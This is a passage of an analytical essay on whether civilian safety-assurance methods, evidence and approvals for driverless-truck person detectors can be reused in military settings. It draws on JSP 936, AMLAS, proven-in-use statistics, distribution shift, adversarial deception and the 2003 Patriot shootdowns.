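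Some weaknesses in weapons testing predate the cuts. When GAO criticised the testing in December 2025, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) quoted an official who said the problems had "persisted through numerous administrations over the past 35 years". There is also no public case of an autonomous weapon that passed its trials because the office was short of staff, though such a case might take years to become public because the evidence would usually be classified.

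### Britain's policy on dependable AI

British programmes have to follow the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, which covers software for personnel departments as well as weapons. It works alongside Defence Standard 00-056 and a companion standard for software, 00-055. Its requirements for learned components would look familiar to a reader of ISO/PAS 8800:

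- Teams must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the training data, and pass new ones up to the engineers responsible for the whole system.
- They must keep training, test and verification data separate and record where the data came from.
- Where nobody can break a requirement down into detailed software rules, they must show that the training algorithm and the data together meet its intent.
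- Plans should explain how the team will control and assure a system that learns during use.

The third requirement responds to the lack of a specification, a problem Salay and Czarnecki described for pedestrian detectors. The ministry acknowledges that engineers often can't trace a requirement into a trained network and back. When the risk is major, it wants them to record why they chose AI over something simpler. It also requires an analysis of which tasks people do and which the AI does, and expects the results to support both safety cases and legal reviews.

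Under JSP 936, an army that buys a civilian robotic system containing AI, such as a driverless truck, must identify the "military delta", the difference between the ODD the system was designed for and the conditions of military use. The army must then test the AI to find out where its performance drops. For use A, the delta might consist of blackout driving, smoke and people in camouflage. The rule doesn't specify how large a drop is tolerable, so the risk owner has to decide.

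The policy is more ambitious than current practice. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the necessary tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military-ethics project, the detailed guidance in Part 2 isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether it fills the gaps. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) went through the requirements of Part 1 and found practical difficulties in applying them.

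JSP 936 still appears to be in force. The UK Ministry of Defence described Part 1 as its principal policy framework for AI in a report that followed the 2025 defence review. The published version dates from November 2024 and is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no newer version seems to be public.

### "Safe to operate itself safely"

After Haddon-Cave's review, the British forces built their safety management around duty holders, who are officers and officials personally responsible for risks to life. More severe risks need approval from more senior duty holders. Duty holders rely on separate assurance from engineers that equipment is *safe to operate* and from training organisations that people can *operate it safely*. Britain similarly checks cars through the annual MOT test and drivers through licensing.

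In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne (a Royal Navy weapon engineer and doctoral student), Lacey and colleagues argue that this division fails when the machine makes the decisions. The engineers who certify hardware don't usually assess judgement, and the instructors who train sailors can't validate a dataset. The paper proposes a third category, in which a highly autonomous system should be shown to be "safe to operate itself safely". This would supplement the existing checks, because the brakes and wiring would still need certificates and maintenance crews would still need training.

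The proposed process starts before procurement, when the organisation defines what it needs and maps everything the system will interact with. A risk assessment then leads to a go/no-go decision, which includes asking whether the job needs autonomy. Specialists assure the training data, computing hardware and software. A system that passes first receives interim accreditation for a particular environment. After it has performed safely and consistently in service, it receives full accreditation, which the authorities can withdraw at any time.

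Interim accreditation is a sensible way to handle a system that nobody can test completely, but a good safety record takes a long time to build. If a mine-disposal robot completes 50 missions without a dangerous error, its owners can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such errors is below about 6% per mission. The proposal also includes feeding data from operations back into training, and retraining could restart the count of error-free missions, as with SOTIF's test drives.

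The comparison to a driving licence also has a problem. An examiner can infer a lot from a 40-minute driving test, because a learner who stops for a child on a crossing will almost certainly recognise a child in a raincoat. A neural network might not, so the examiner would have to test that case as well. Spayne and colleagues recognise that nobody can guarantee how a system will respond to a novel situation, so they rely heavily on checking data and monitoring behaviour.

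The researchers had done little validation when they presented the work in 2024. They had interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry, most of whom confused automated systems, which follow preset rules, with autonomous ones. This confusion supports the case for clearer categories, but it doesn't show that the new assurance model prevents accidents. The researchers called the model hypothetical and their conclusions preliminary. They had not yet applied the model to a real system, and planned to try it on fictional scenarios with focus groups.

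They also concluded that buying autonomous systems for widespread use was "unviable at this time", largely because assurance costs so much. The drones over Zaporizhzhia suggest that a force at war may use such systems without that assurance.

### Three regimes side by side

Military system safety engineers ask much the same question as those in the car industry, but they work for the same ministries as the weapons reviewers.

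| | Driving standards and UN rules | Military system safety | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is the risk to road users low enough? | Is the risk of unintended harm low enough for a responsible official to accept? | Would the law forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances? |
| Evidence | Hazard analysis, simulation, track and road tests, data from the fleet | Hazard analysis, software checks, realistic trials; in Britain, a safety case | Technical description, intended use and targets, performance in expected conditions |
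| Decision-maker | The company; under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority | Acquisition officials in the US, duty holders in Britain; senior review for some autonomous weapons | The state acquiring the weapon, on legal advice |
| Treatment of learning | ISO/PAS 8800: validate and approve a retrained model before release | US: retest changes, and repeat senior review if they are substantial; Britain: plan how to control learning in use | No explicit rule; the ICRC calls for a new review after modification, but states dispute the threshold |

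## What can be transferred: methods, arguments, evidence and approvals

When an army buys the truck's person detector for an unarmed supply vehicle (use A), it could reuse four different products of the civilian assurance work:

- a method, or way of working, such as SOTIF's search for triggering conditions
- an argument pattern, which is a line of reasoning with blanks for the details of a particular system
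- a body of evidence, such as the results of the detection trials
- an approval, which is an authority's decision that the system may go into use

Each item on the list requires more trust than the one above it. An army that borrows a method only has to trust that the procedure is sound, and then does all the work itself, while one that borrows an approval relies on someone else's judgement instead of its own. A supplier who says that a safety case "carries over" could mean any of the four, so a buyer should ask which.

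### Four premises

The case for transfer rests on four premises:

1. Both domains need justified confidence that a component meets a stated requirement in stated conditions.
2. The methods for gaining that confidence do not depend on the component's purpose.
3. The armed forces can state their requirement as precisely as a civilian company can.
4. The old evidence still holds in the new conditions, or the army can renew it.

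| What the army reuses | Premises it needs | What the army still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 1 and 2 | All the analysis and testing |
| Argument pattern | 1, 2 and 3 | Fill in the blanks and look for missing steps |
| Evidence | All four | Compare the conditions and repeat tests where they differ |
| Approval | All four, plus agreement between the two authorities | Confirm that the approval covers its vehicle and its use |

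An argument pattern needs a precise requirement to use as its top-level claim. This is easy to state for a supply truck, which should not hit anybody, but a weapon needs a definition of whom it may lawfully attack. Evidence also has to fit the new conditions, which change most on a battlefield. Transferring an approval also requires the two authorities to agree on how much risk is tolerable, since they can disagree about this even when they look at the same evidence.

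### The same kind of confidence

Civilian and military engineers at least use the same definition of a safety case. *A regulator's expectations for safety case re-use* (Eaton, 2013), which gives the view of a safety engineer at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, defines a safety case in the same words as the British defence standard. The practical rules also overlap, for example those on training and test data in JSP 936 and ISO/PAS 8800.

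An obvious objection is that armed forces accept more risk. *Integrating Process Standards for System Safety Analysis to Enhance Efficiency* (Guldal and Andersson, 2020) gives the example of leaving out backup systems to make a military aircraft lighter, faster and more manoeuvrable. Monkhouse expects people to tolerate some risk from military AI if it saves lives on the battlefield, whereas a single high-profile failure could turn the public against a robotaxi project.

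But these differences change only the number in the requirement. If a haulage company allows its detector to miss one person in 1,000 and an army allows one in 500, both still have to measure how many people the detector misses. The first premise therefore holds for use A, though it covers only the component, not the rest of the truck.

### Methods

The second premise is easiest to test with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), because engineers have applied this method from the University of York to very different jobs. It has six stages:

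1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Translate these into requirements that engineers can test a model against.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify the model independently of its development.
6. Install the model in the real system, test it there and plan how to monitor it.

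*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second stage with a self-driving car. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, it has to identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. For the model, this means that the box it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Translating the vehicle's requirement into a requirement for the model would work the same way for an army truck.

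*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of AMLAS for software that recommends sepsis treatment, a pedestrian emergency-braking system and a satellite-based wildfire alert. The wildfire team had to control two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, which are similar to the braking system's hazards of missing a person and braking for nobody. AMLAS has also supported guidance from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research body.

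These projects are good evidence that people can use the method in many fields, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it. AMLAS concentrates on models trained with labelled examples, such as the person detector. A system that learns by trial and error would need an adapted version.

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, which York's companion method, SACE, helps engineers work out. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages, beginning with the operating context and hazardous scenarios and ending with verification. One stage covers what happens when a system leaves its intended context, as an army truck might if it turned off a mapped road. SACE applies to a single autonomous system and does not explicitly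 cover the extra risks of several working together, such as in a driverless convoy.

SACE also needs somebody else to define "sufficiently safe". It leaves legal and ethical questions to separate guidance and takes the resulting acceptance criteria as given. The York methods can therefore serve many purposes. Once other people have settled the purpose, the methods for checking data, training a model and testing it don't need to change much.

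The second premise is less secure when engineers list and rate possible harms, before they write the requirements. ISO 26262's controllability ratings, for example, depend on the people involved. Monkhouse points out that military personnel usually have extensive training with their vehicles, while robotaxi passengers have none. A rating for a public road could therefore be wrong on a base even if the hazard is the same, so the army has to redo the ratings, though it can keep the scale.

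Some guidance avoids this problem by being very general. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), from the British working group SASWG, offers objectives for all domains without tying them to a development approach or a type of safety argument. It stays general by using words like "appropriate", so each project must decide what is appropriate.

An army can use civilian methods without giving up its own procedures. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, argue that autonomy calls for adding to existing safety processes, especially for perception and decision-making, but not for replacing them. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, make a similar case for electronics in American military vehicles. They note that MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which safety measures suit each level of risk,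 and they fill this gap with measures from ISO 26262.

However, the two standards' risk levels do not match. An engineer can't convert the ASIL D rating of the truck's braking fault into a military rating, because the military matrix uses the probability of an accident in place of exposure and controllability. The engineer can still use the tests that ISO recommends for ASIL D.

For use A, the army could add AMLAS, SOTIF and parts of ISO 26262 to its usual system-safety work. It would have to draw up its own list of hazards, which might include a platoon running along the road before dawn. Civilian engineers can also bring these methods to military projects. HORIBA MIRA, the British automotive engineering company where Monkhouse works, has led a project on autonomous military resupply, according to Defence Procurement International's *HORIBA MIRA leads £3m contract for an end-to-end autonomous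 resupply system*. The project's vehicle, VIKING, uses AI to operate autonomously.

### Argument patterns

Each stage of AMLAS comes with an argument pattern. A simplified version of the pattern for verification looks like this, with curly brackets around the blanks:

- Claim: the detector meets {safety requirement}.
- Reason: {test results} show that it meets the requirement on the test data.
- Reason: the test data are sufficient for {operating context}.
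- Reason: the test computer is sufficiently similar to the one in the vehicle.

The truck company would write "mapped interstates, in daylight and dry weather" as the operating context. If the army writes "base roads, day and night", comparing the two shows that the company's daytime trials are not enough. The pattern is useful because it exposes this gap, even though the evidence doesn't carry over.

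A pattern can also give false confidence. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing arguments inappropriately may be dangerous, and *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) says that reuse through patterns is still challenging. A team might fill in every blank without asking whether the pattern lacks a step.

The truck's original argument, for interstates, was that the detector finds people at 200 metres and the truck needs at most 160 metres to stop. On a base with a speed limit of 40 km/h, the truck might stop in about 20 metres, which widens the margin for people the detector can see from far away. But if a soldier steps out from between two parked vehicles 10 metres ahead, the truck will hit the soldier however good its detector is. The army needs to add a claim about how slowly the truck passes parked vehicles, because putting new numbers into the interstate argument doesn't cover this case.

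Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this kind of form-filling in a set of templates that Dstl funded. They contrast templates that resemble a legal form for a will, where the thinking is complete and the user only adds details, with scaffolding that helps users develop their own argument. They chose to write the second kind. Their templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor with a learned component, and changes to the system over time.

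The templates also prompt users to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If the claim is that the detector finds people at 200 metres, a recorded miss at 50 metres would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If every volunteer in the trials wore a bright jacket, the claim might still be true, but the trials would be weak evidence for it.

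The approach also includes substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. A side claim must justify the replacement. This closely matches what an army does when it reuses a safety argument. In use A, "the detector works on the company's truck" becomes "the detector works on the army's truck". The side claim is that the two trucks and their surroundings are alike in every way that affects detection. Writing this down gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

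Bloomfield and colleagues expected users of their templates to work under UK rules, including some defence requirements, yet their supporting material includes civilian data on traffic-light detection and self-driving cars. A defence laboratory was evidently willing to pay for arguments that drew on civilian driving. But the templates were written for discussion and review, so they are not evidence that a military vehicle has been approved using them.

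ISO 26262 has its own arrangement for reuse, the safety element out of context, which is a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind, such as a computer chip for several carmakers. The supplier records its assumptions about what safety requirements the part will have to meet and how the rest of the vehicle will behave. The vehicle maker then checks each assumption. If one is false, the companies have to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

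Here is how an army might check the detector for daily use on a base:

| Supplier's assumption | Is it true on the base? |
|---|---|
| The camera is 2.5 metres above the road | Yes, if the army mounts it at the same height |
| The truck can stop within 160 metres | Yes, easily, at base speeds |
| The truck drives in daylight and dry weather | Not for night deliveries or in rain |
| The computer and software libraries are the same as in the trials | Not if the army fits its own computer |

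The supplier probably didn't record that people on the road would be wearing civilian clothes. *Transferable Safety*, a BAE Systems presentation (Fenn, 2013), warns that the missing context is often something the original designer thought too obvious to mention. The army therefore has to look for unstated assumptions as well as check the stated ones. It is better placed to do this than the supplier because it knows what its soldiers wear.

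### Evidence

To reuse part of a safety case, Eaton requires the contexts of the two uses to be identical. This is unlikely for any sizeable part, so the new user has to do extra work to account for the differences. *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, an earlier proposal from York by Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid, also concentrates on analysing what has changed between two applications.

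Small technical changes can affect whether evidence still applies. Fenn asks how much evidence would still apply if a second aircraft used software with exactly the same functions but a different compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine), a faster processor or a different schedule for running tasks. Paterson and colleagues give a similar example for learned components, a traffic sign detector that has to run on a small computer in the vehicle. This requires a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. The detector may then perform worse, so they repeat the verification on the vehicle's computer. An army that fitted the truck's detector to its own hardware might also have to store the weights less precisely, and would then need to check before relying on the original trials.

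A long service record may not avoid these difficulties. ISO 26262 allows a company to rely on a part's history in the field instead of some of the development work the standard would otherwise require. To make this proven-in-use argument, the company has to check that the part is the same, or that any changes are harmless, and that the new conditions of use match the old ones. It also has to show that it would have heard about failures.

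The standard's target for ASIL D is a record of about 1.2 billion hours without an observed failure that could have violated a safety goal. This would show with 70% confidence that such failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Ten million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would reach the target in under four months. Kodiak's 35 driverless oilfield trucks would need almost 7,000 years, even if each ran for 5,000 hours a year.

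A proven-in-use argument is therefore realistic for a mass-produced switch but not yet for a driverless truck's detector, which engineers may also retrain several times a year. Adelard, the company behind the Dstl templates, likewise doubts that evidence from trials and experience is enough to justify learned systems. An army should still read reports of pedestrians the detector missed on the interstate, because they may reveal a weakness that also exists on the base.

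*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) explores how to keep some of the old evidence when a model changes. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze large parts of a network and retrain the rest on new data. In transfer assurance, engineers keep parts of the safety case fixed and reassess the others.

The developers first build the component and its safety case with AMLAS, and add monitors for changes that would undermine the case. When a monitor raises an alarm, people work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may then restrict how the system is used, or retrain the model and repeat only the relevant parts of AMLAS.

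One of their examples is an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87. Its safety case assumes that it will encounter a certain class of object once every ten hours of operation. At that rate, it would misclassify such an object about once every 77 hours. If it encountered one every hour, the same classifier would make a mistake about once every eight hours. A monitor that counts encounters would reveal the problem. Use A could have the same problem, since a truck on a busy base meets far more pedestrians than one on an interstate.

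Picardi and colleagues offer only illustrations like this one, with no results from a real system and no measurement of how much work the process saves. They also acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained model. This is a serious gap, because a network's behaviour can change even when most of its weights are frozen. If engineers retrain the last few layers to recognise camouflage, the detector could get worse at recognising children. The labels on the old images would still be correct, but the engineers would have to rerun the old tests.

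*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that updating a component may require only local checks if the component still provides the guarantees the rest of the system relies on, but it still lists the evolution of safety cases as a subject that needs research.

For use A, the army can probably keep the braking tests if it buys the same truck and carries no heavier loads. It can also keep the daylight detection trials for people in ordinary clothes if the camera and computer are the same. Those trials don't cover people in camouflage, who may be harder to detect. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 in ordinary clothes and one in 20 in camouflage. If half the people on the base's roads wear camouflage, the detector will miss about one person in 40 overall, roughly 25 times the rate for ordinary clothes.

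The army could test whether the problem is this bad by closing a road and having soldiers in uniform stand or walk in front of the truck, with a safety driver ready to brake. About 3,000 independent trials without a missed detection would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 in those conditions. The trials would take a few weeks on a base, but they would be hard to arrange on a supply route under fire.

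### Approvals

Aviation has much more experience than the car industry of moving assurance work between civilian and military authorities. Britain has used American-certified aircraft, but Fenn reports that it did not accept a direct transfer of the existing safety certification. This is limited evidence, because Fenn mentions it in one line and doesn't name the aircraft or say whether the certificates were civil or military. Still, it shows that even a close ally's approval was not enough on its own.

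Fenn's comparison of civil and military standards helps explain why approvals are hard to transfer. Both require engineers to identify harmful behaviour, rate its severity, find ways to make it less likely and decide how much assurance those measures need. But under the British military standard, engineers can take account of anything that could stop a hazard from becoming an accident, and only the functions that reduce the risk need assurance. Under the civil standard, the level of assurance applies to the whole piece of equipment and is lowered only if there are independent systems. The evidence for a radio could therefore be enough for one authority but not for the other.

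The European Defence Agency's *EMAD 20* (2019) nevertheless reports that European forces often use civil airworthiness codes to show that military equipment meets its requirements. Guldal and Andersson studied how Norway's defence procurement agency could make better use of civil standards when it certifies changes to military aircraft. A civil aircraft generally has to meet every requirement in its code, whereas military authorities can accept partial compliance, or drop a requirement, to meet an operational need.

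The Norwegian study recommends aiming for the civil safety level first. Where an aircraft falls short, engineers should assess and record the remaining risk, and reduce it by other means if they can. This would also be sensible for use A, because the army would have to explain each departure from the civilian safety case. But the study is a proposal based on a comparison of standards and interviews in a single project, and it did not measure whether the approach saves time or prevents accidents.

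The best example of a reused approval is between two armed forces. Norway based its airworthiness approval of the P-8A Poseidon, a maritime patrol aircraft, on approvals Britain had already issued. This saved about 50 person-years of work, according to the Norwegian Defence Materiel Agency's *European military aircraft design organization approval*. The two countries had the same aircraft and could work from common European military airworthiness requirements. Work on those requirements began more than 20 years before the agency received its own approval under them in October 2023.

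Driverless trucks don't have a common set of civil and military rules like this. In the United States, there is no federal approval for the army to rely on, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A European army might one day buy a truck approved under UN Regulation No. 185. If it drove the unmodified truck in daylight on quiet base roads within the ODD, the approval would be strong evidence that the truck was safe enough. It would be much weaker evidence if the truck had a different computer, carried a heavier load or drove at night.

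The army would also remain responsible for the risk. Eaton stresses that a regulator who approves a safety case does not take over the risk from the organisation that submitted it. Regulators want to know whether the applicant understands what makes the system safe. An army that submitted the supplier's safety case without reading it would not show that understanding, even if the safety case was entirely correct.

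## How battlefield conditions and an adversary undo road evidence

An army that buys the truck's person detector for use on a quiet base can reuse some of the civilian trial results and repeat the other trials. Near a front line, the civilian results are much weaker evidence. The first step in working out how much weaker is to establish what a clean test record proves on the road, where hardly anybody tries to fool the truck.

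### What a clean record proves

Suppose a detector fails with an unknown probability p in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

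p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, and 3,000 support a limit of about 0.1%.

In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The rate later rose but was back to 1.10 in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

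In practice, 275 million miles is a minimum. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing by having none. Even a fleet twice as safe would pass only about 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, and they conclude that developers can't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone.

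One objection is that the calculation considers only mileage. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody would build such a vehicle without many precautions, so test miles should add to the confidence engineers already have. The contributor still finds it useful to ask whether a claim would hold if nothing changed between testing and use, because some developers claim great safety on far too little evidence even under that assumption.

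The rule of three depends on several assumptions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, take most of them from IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety:

1. The trials contain each kind of situation in the same proportions as real use.
2. The trials are independent as regards the cause of a failure.
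3. Testers notice every failure.
4. There are more than 100 trials and no failures.
5. The system does not change during or after the tests.

A nuclear reactor's shutdown system comes close to meeting them. At Sizewell B, a British power station, testers ran the computer-based system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim that it would fail in no more than one emergency per 1,000. Such systems return to the same starting state after each shutdown, so one test does not influence the next. Testers can also easily tell whether the reactor would have shut down.

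The truck's detector is a harder case. If engineers film 30 volunteers and take 100 frames of each, they have 3,000 images. But a detector that misses someone because of a dark coat will probably miss that person in all 100 frames, so the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. Assessors can allow for this. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds by including doubts about independence in the calculation. But a war also changes the proportions in the first assumption, and better statistics on the old trials can't correct for that.

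### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose the detector errs in 0.1% of clear scenes and 10% of scenes obscured by smoke or dust. Its overall error rate depends on how often the truck meets each kind.

| Share of obscured scenes | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, on the interstate | 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% | 0.199% |
| 50%, on a supply route near the front | 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% | 5.05% |
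| 100%, because an enemy always creates them | 1 × 10% | 10% |

All three rows describe the same network. A supplier who quotes 0.199% would be right about the interstate, but the army would see about 25 times as many errors on the supply route.

The army can calculate a limit even if the supplier reports only the overall rate. The new error rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's new frequency times its error rate. Each new frequency equals the old one multiplied by the ratio of new to old. Replacing every ratio with the largest one can only increase the sum, so:

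new error rate ≤ old error rate × largest ratio of new to old frequency

In the example, the share of obscured scenes rises from 1% to 50%, a factor of 50, so the limit is 50 × 0.199%, or 9.95%. The true figure is 5.05% because about half of the old errors happened in clear scenes, which have become rarer. If all the old errors had happened in obscured scenes, the true figure would equal the limit. This is a good reason to ask the supplier for separate error rates for clear and obscured scenes. The limit also assumes that each condition stays as hard as it was, which may be false if the old "obscured" scenes contained morning mist and the new ones contain a smokescreen.

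If a condition was absent from the trials, its old frequency is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the limit is useless. Suppose nobody in the trials wore camouflage, but people in camouflage appear in 20% of scenes on the supply route. If the other scenes have the same mix as the trials, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 20%. Driving another 275 million miles on the interstate would not narrow that range.

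Rare conditions can be nearly as troublesome. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system that has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, only six of them in the rarest of five classes. If the mix of classes stays the same, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of cases, the upper bound rises to about 4%, 40 times as high. With 300 more tests in that class, a ten-point shift towards any class would raise the bound by at most a factor of 2.3. Adding 300 tests to every class would eliminate the increase and make the test programme half as large again. The extra tests are worth running, but testers can add them only for classes they know exist.

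Detectors can perform much worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis and colleagues added 15 kinds of artificial distortion, including fog, snow and blur, to images from three standard datasets. Detectors' performance fell to as little as 30–60% of its original level, although training on restyled images recovered much of the loss. These detectors are now old, so the percentages don't predict how a 2026 model would perform.

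Fudzilla's *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021) reports a general's description of an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own output suggested higher accuracy. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the result doesn't show which change lowered its accuracy. The public account is also thin, and the article doesn't give the number of trials.

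Engineers may make a system less reliable in some conditions by tuning it for others. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning could improve its results in Europe and weaken them in the tropics, where nobody is checking. This is a position paper and reports no test of such a weapon, but the same effect is plausible in any detector that engineers repeatedly adjust against the same trials.

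### An opponent chooses the scene

Rain can greatly increase a detector's error rate, but it does not fall more often where the detector is weak, so engineers can weight their test results by the number of wet days in a region. An enemy who discovers that smoke raises the error rate from 0.1% to 10% can make smoke whenever a convoy passes. The army then needs to know the error rate in the worst condition the enemy can create, because the average over all conditions no longer reflects what its trucks will face.

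People may also change how they look. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, expect weapons that recognise people to encourage disguise, camouflage and decoys, and want testers to ask whether a system can cope with them. In use C, where the detector nominates people as targets, fighters would have a strong incentive to look like civilians to the software, and any resulting error could harm real civilians.

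In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu and colleagues tested deliberate deception by printing a pattern on a shirt to make a common person detector overlook the wearer. The pattern worked in 74% of frames in digital tests and 57% in physical ones, compared with 18% for an earlier method. Newer detectors may be harder to fool, and the researchers knew which detector they were targeting. But an opponent may also know this. Ukrainian experts recovered an unencrypted module from the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, and an enemy could similarly learn about an army's detector from a captured truck.

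A pattern like this would be extremely rare on the interstate unless someone put it there. Vehicles could drive hundreds of millions of miles without encountering one, so the road record would contain no evidence of the failure.

A successful deception can also work against every vehicle with the same network. Suppose two trucks each miss 10% of people in smoke. If their detectors make independent errors, both will miss the same person about 1% of the time. If they run the same network and see the person from similar angles, both could miss that person almost 10% of the time, so the second truck adds little protection. Carmakers face shared faults too, but usually nobody on a public road is looking for a fault to exploit. An enemy can reuse a trick until the army notices it and changes the software.

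Average scores can hide such a weakness. One way to measure a network's robustness is to find how much each test image must change before the network gives a different answer, and then average the results. If 99 images can withstand a change of 10 units and one can withstand only 0.1, the average is 9.9, but an opponent needs only the weak one. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues, including staff from Britain's defence laboratory, say such averages are often misleading. They instead estimate how likely the network is to misclassify a random input, taking into account how often each kind of input occurs in use. They tried this approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

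This is a better measure for a supply truck that nobody is attacking. Its weak point against an enemy is the assumption of randomness, because the enemy doesn't draw scenes from the distribution the engineers estimated. The obvious alternative is to require the network to give the right answer under every possible change to every image, but Dong and colleagues accept that a network will very rarely achieve this in practice.

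### What the automotive rules cover

UL 4600 requires a security plan and calls for developers to consider malicious acts that could make a vehicle unsafe, but it leaves detailed security methods to other standards. ISO/SAE 21434 provides much of that detail for road vehicles. Under it, engineers identify what an attacker might want to compromise, assess how feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do, and keep reviewing threats after launch. UN Regulation No. 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of type approval in the countries that apply it.

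Most of this work concerns attacks on the vehicle's electronics, such as altered software or false messages. But someone can try to deceive a detector without touching the electronics, by wearing a patterned shirt or lighting a smoke canister. Engineers can include physical deception in their threat analysis, and a careful company would, but none of these rules sets a maximum error rate for a detector that someone is trying to fool.

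That assumption is defensible on a public road, where few people would gain anything by making a truck overlook them. The army can't make it for a supply route, where the enemy's whole aim could be to stop or misdirect the truck. A security case written for the interstate would at best cover the thieves and vandals its writers expected.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Evidence can fail in war even without enemy deception. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot, a US air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, and both of its crew died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18C, whose pilot died. These accidents show what can happen when a system meets a mix of targets very different from the one its designers had in mind. They are not examples of a learned component failing,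 because the inquiries describe classification criteria that people had programmed into Patriot.

Patriot did well against missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts nine interceptions in nine engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software "seemed to be a poor match" for these conditions. The system was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust it because they would need to in a heavy missile attack.

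The reliability of an alarm depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft. Suppose the software recognises every real missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In an attack with 500 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, practically every alarm would be correct. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, there would be about four false alarms, so a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about three times in ten. To show that the error rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 friendly sorties without a mistake. Successful missile interceptions would not count towards that total.

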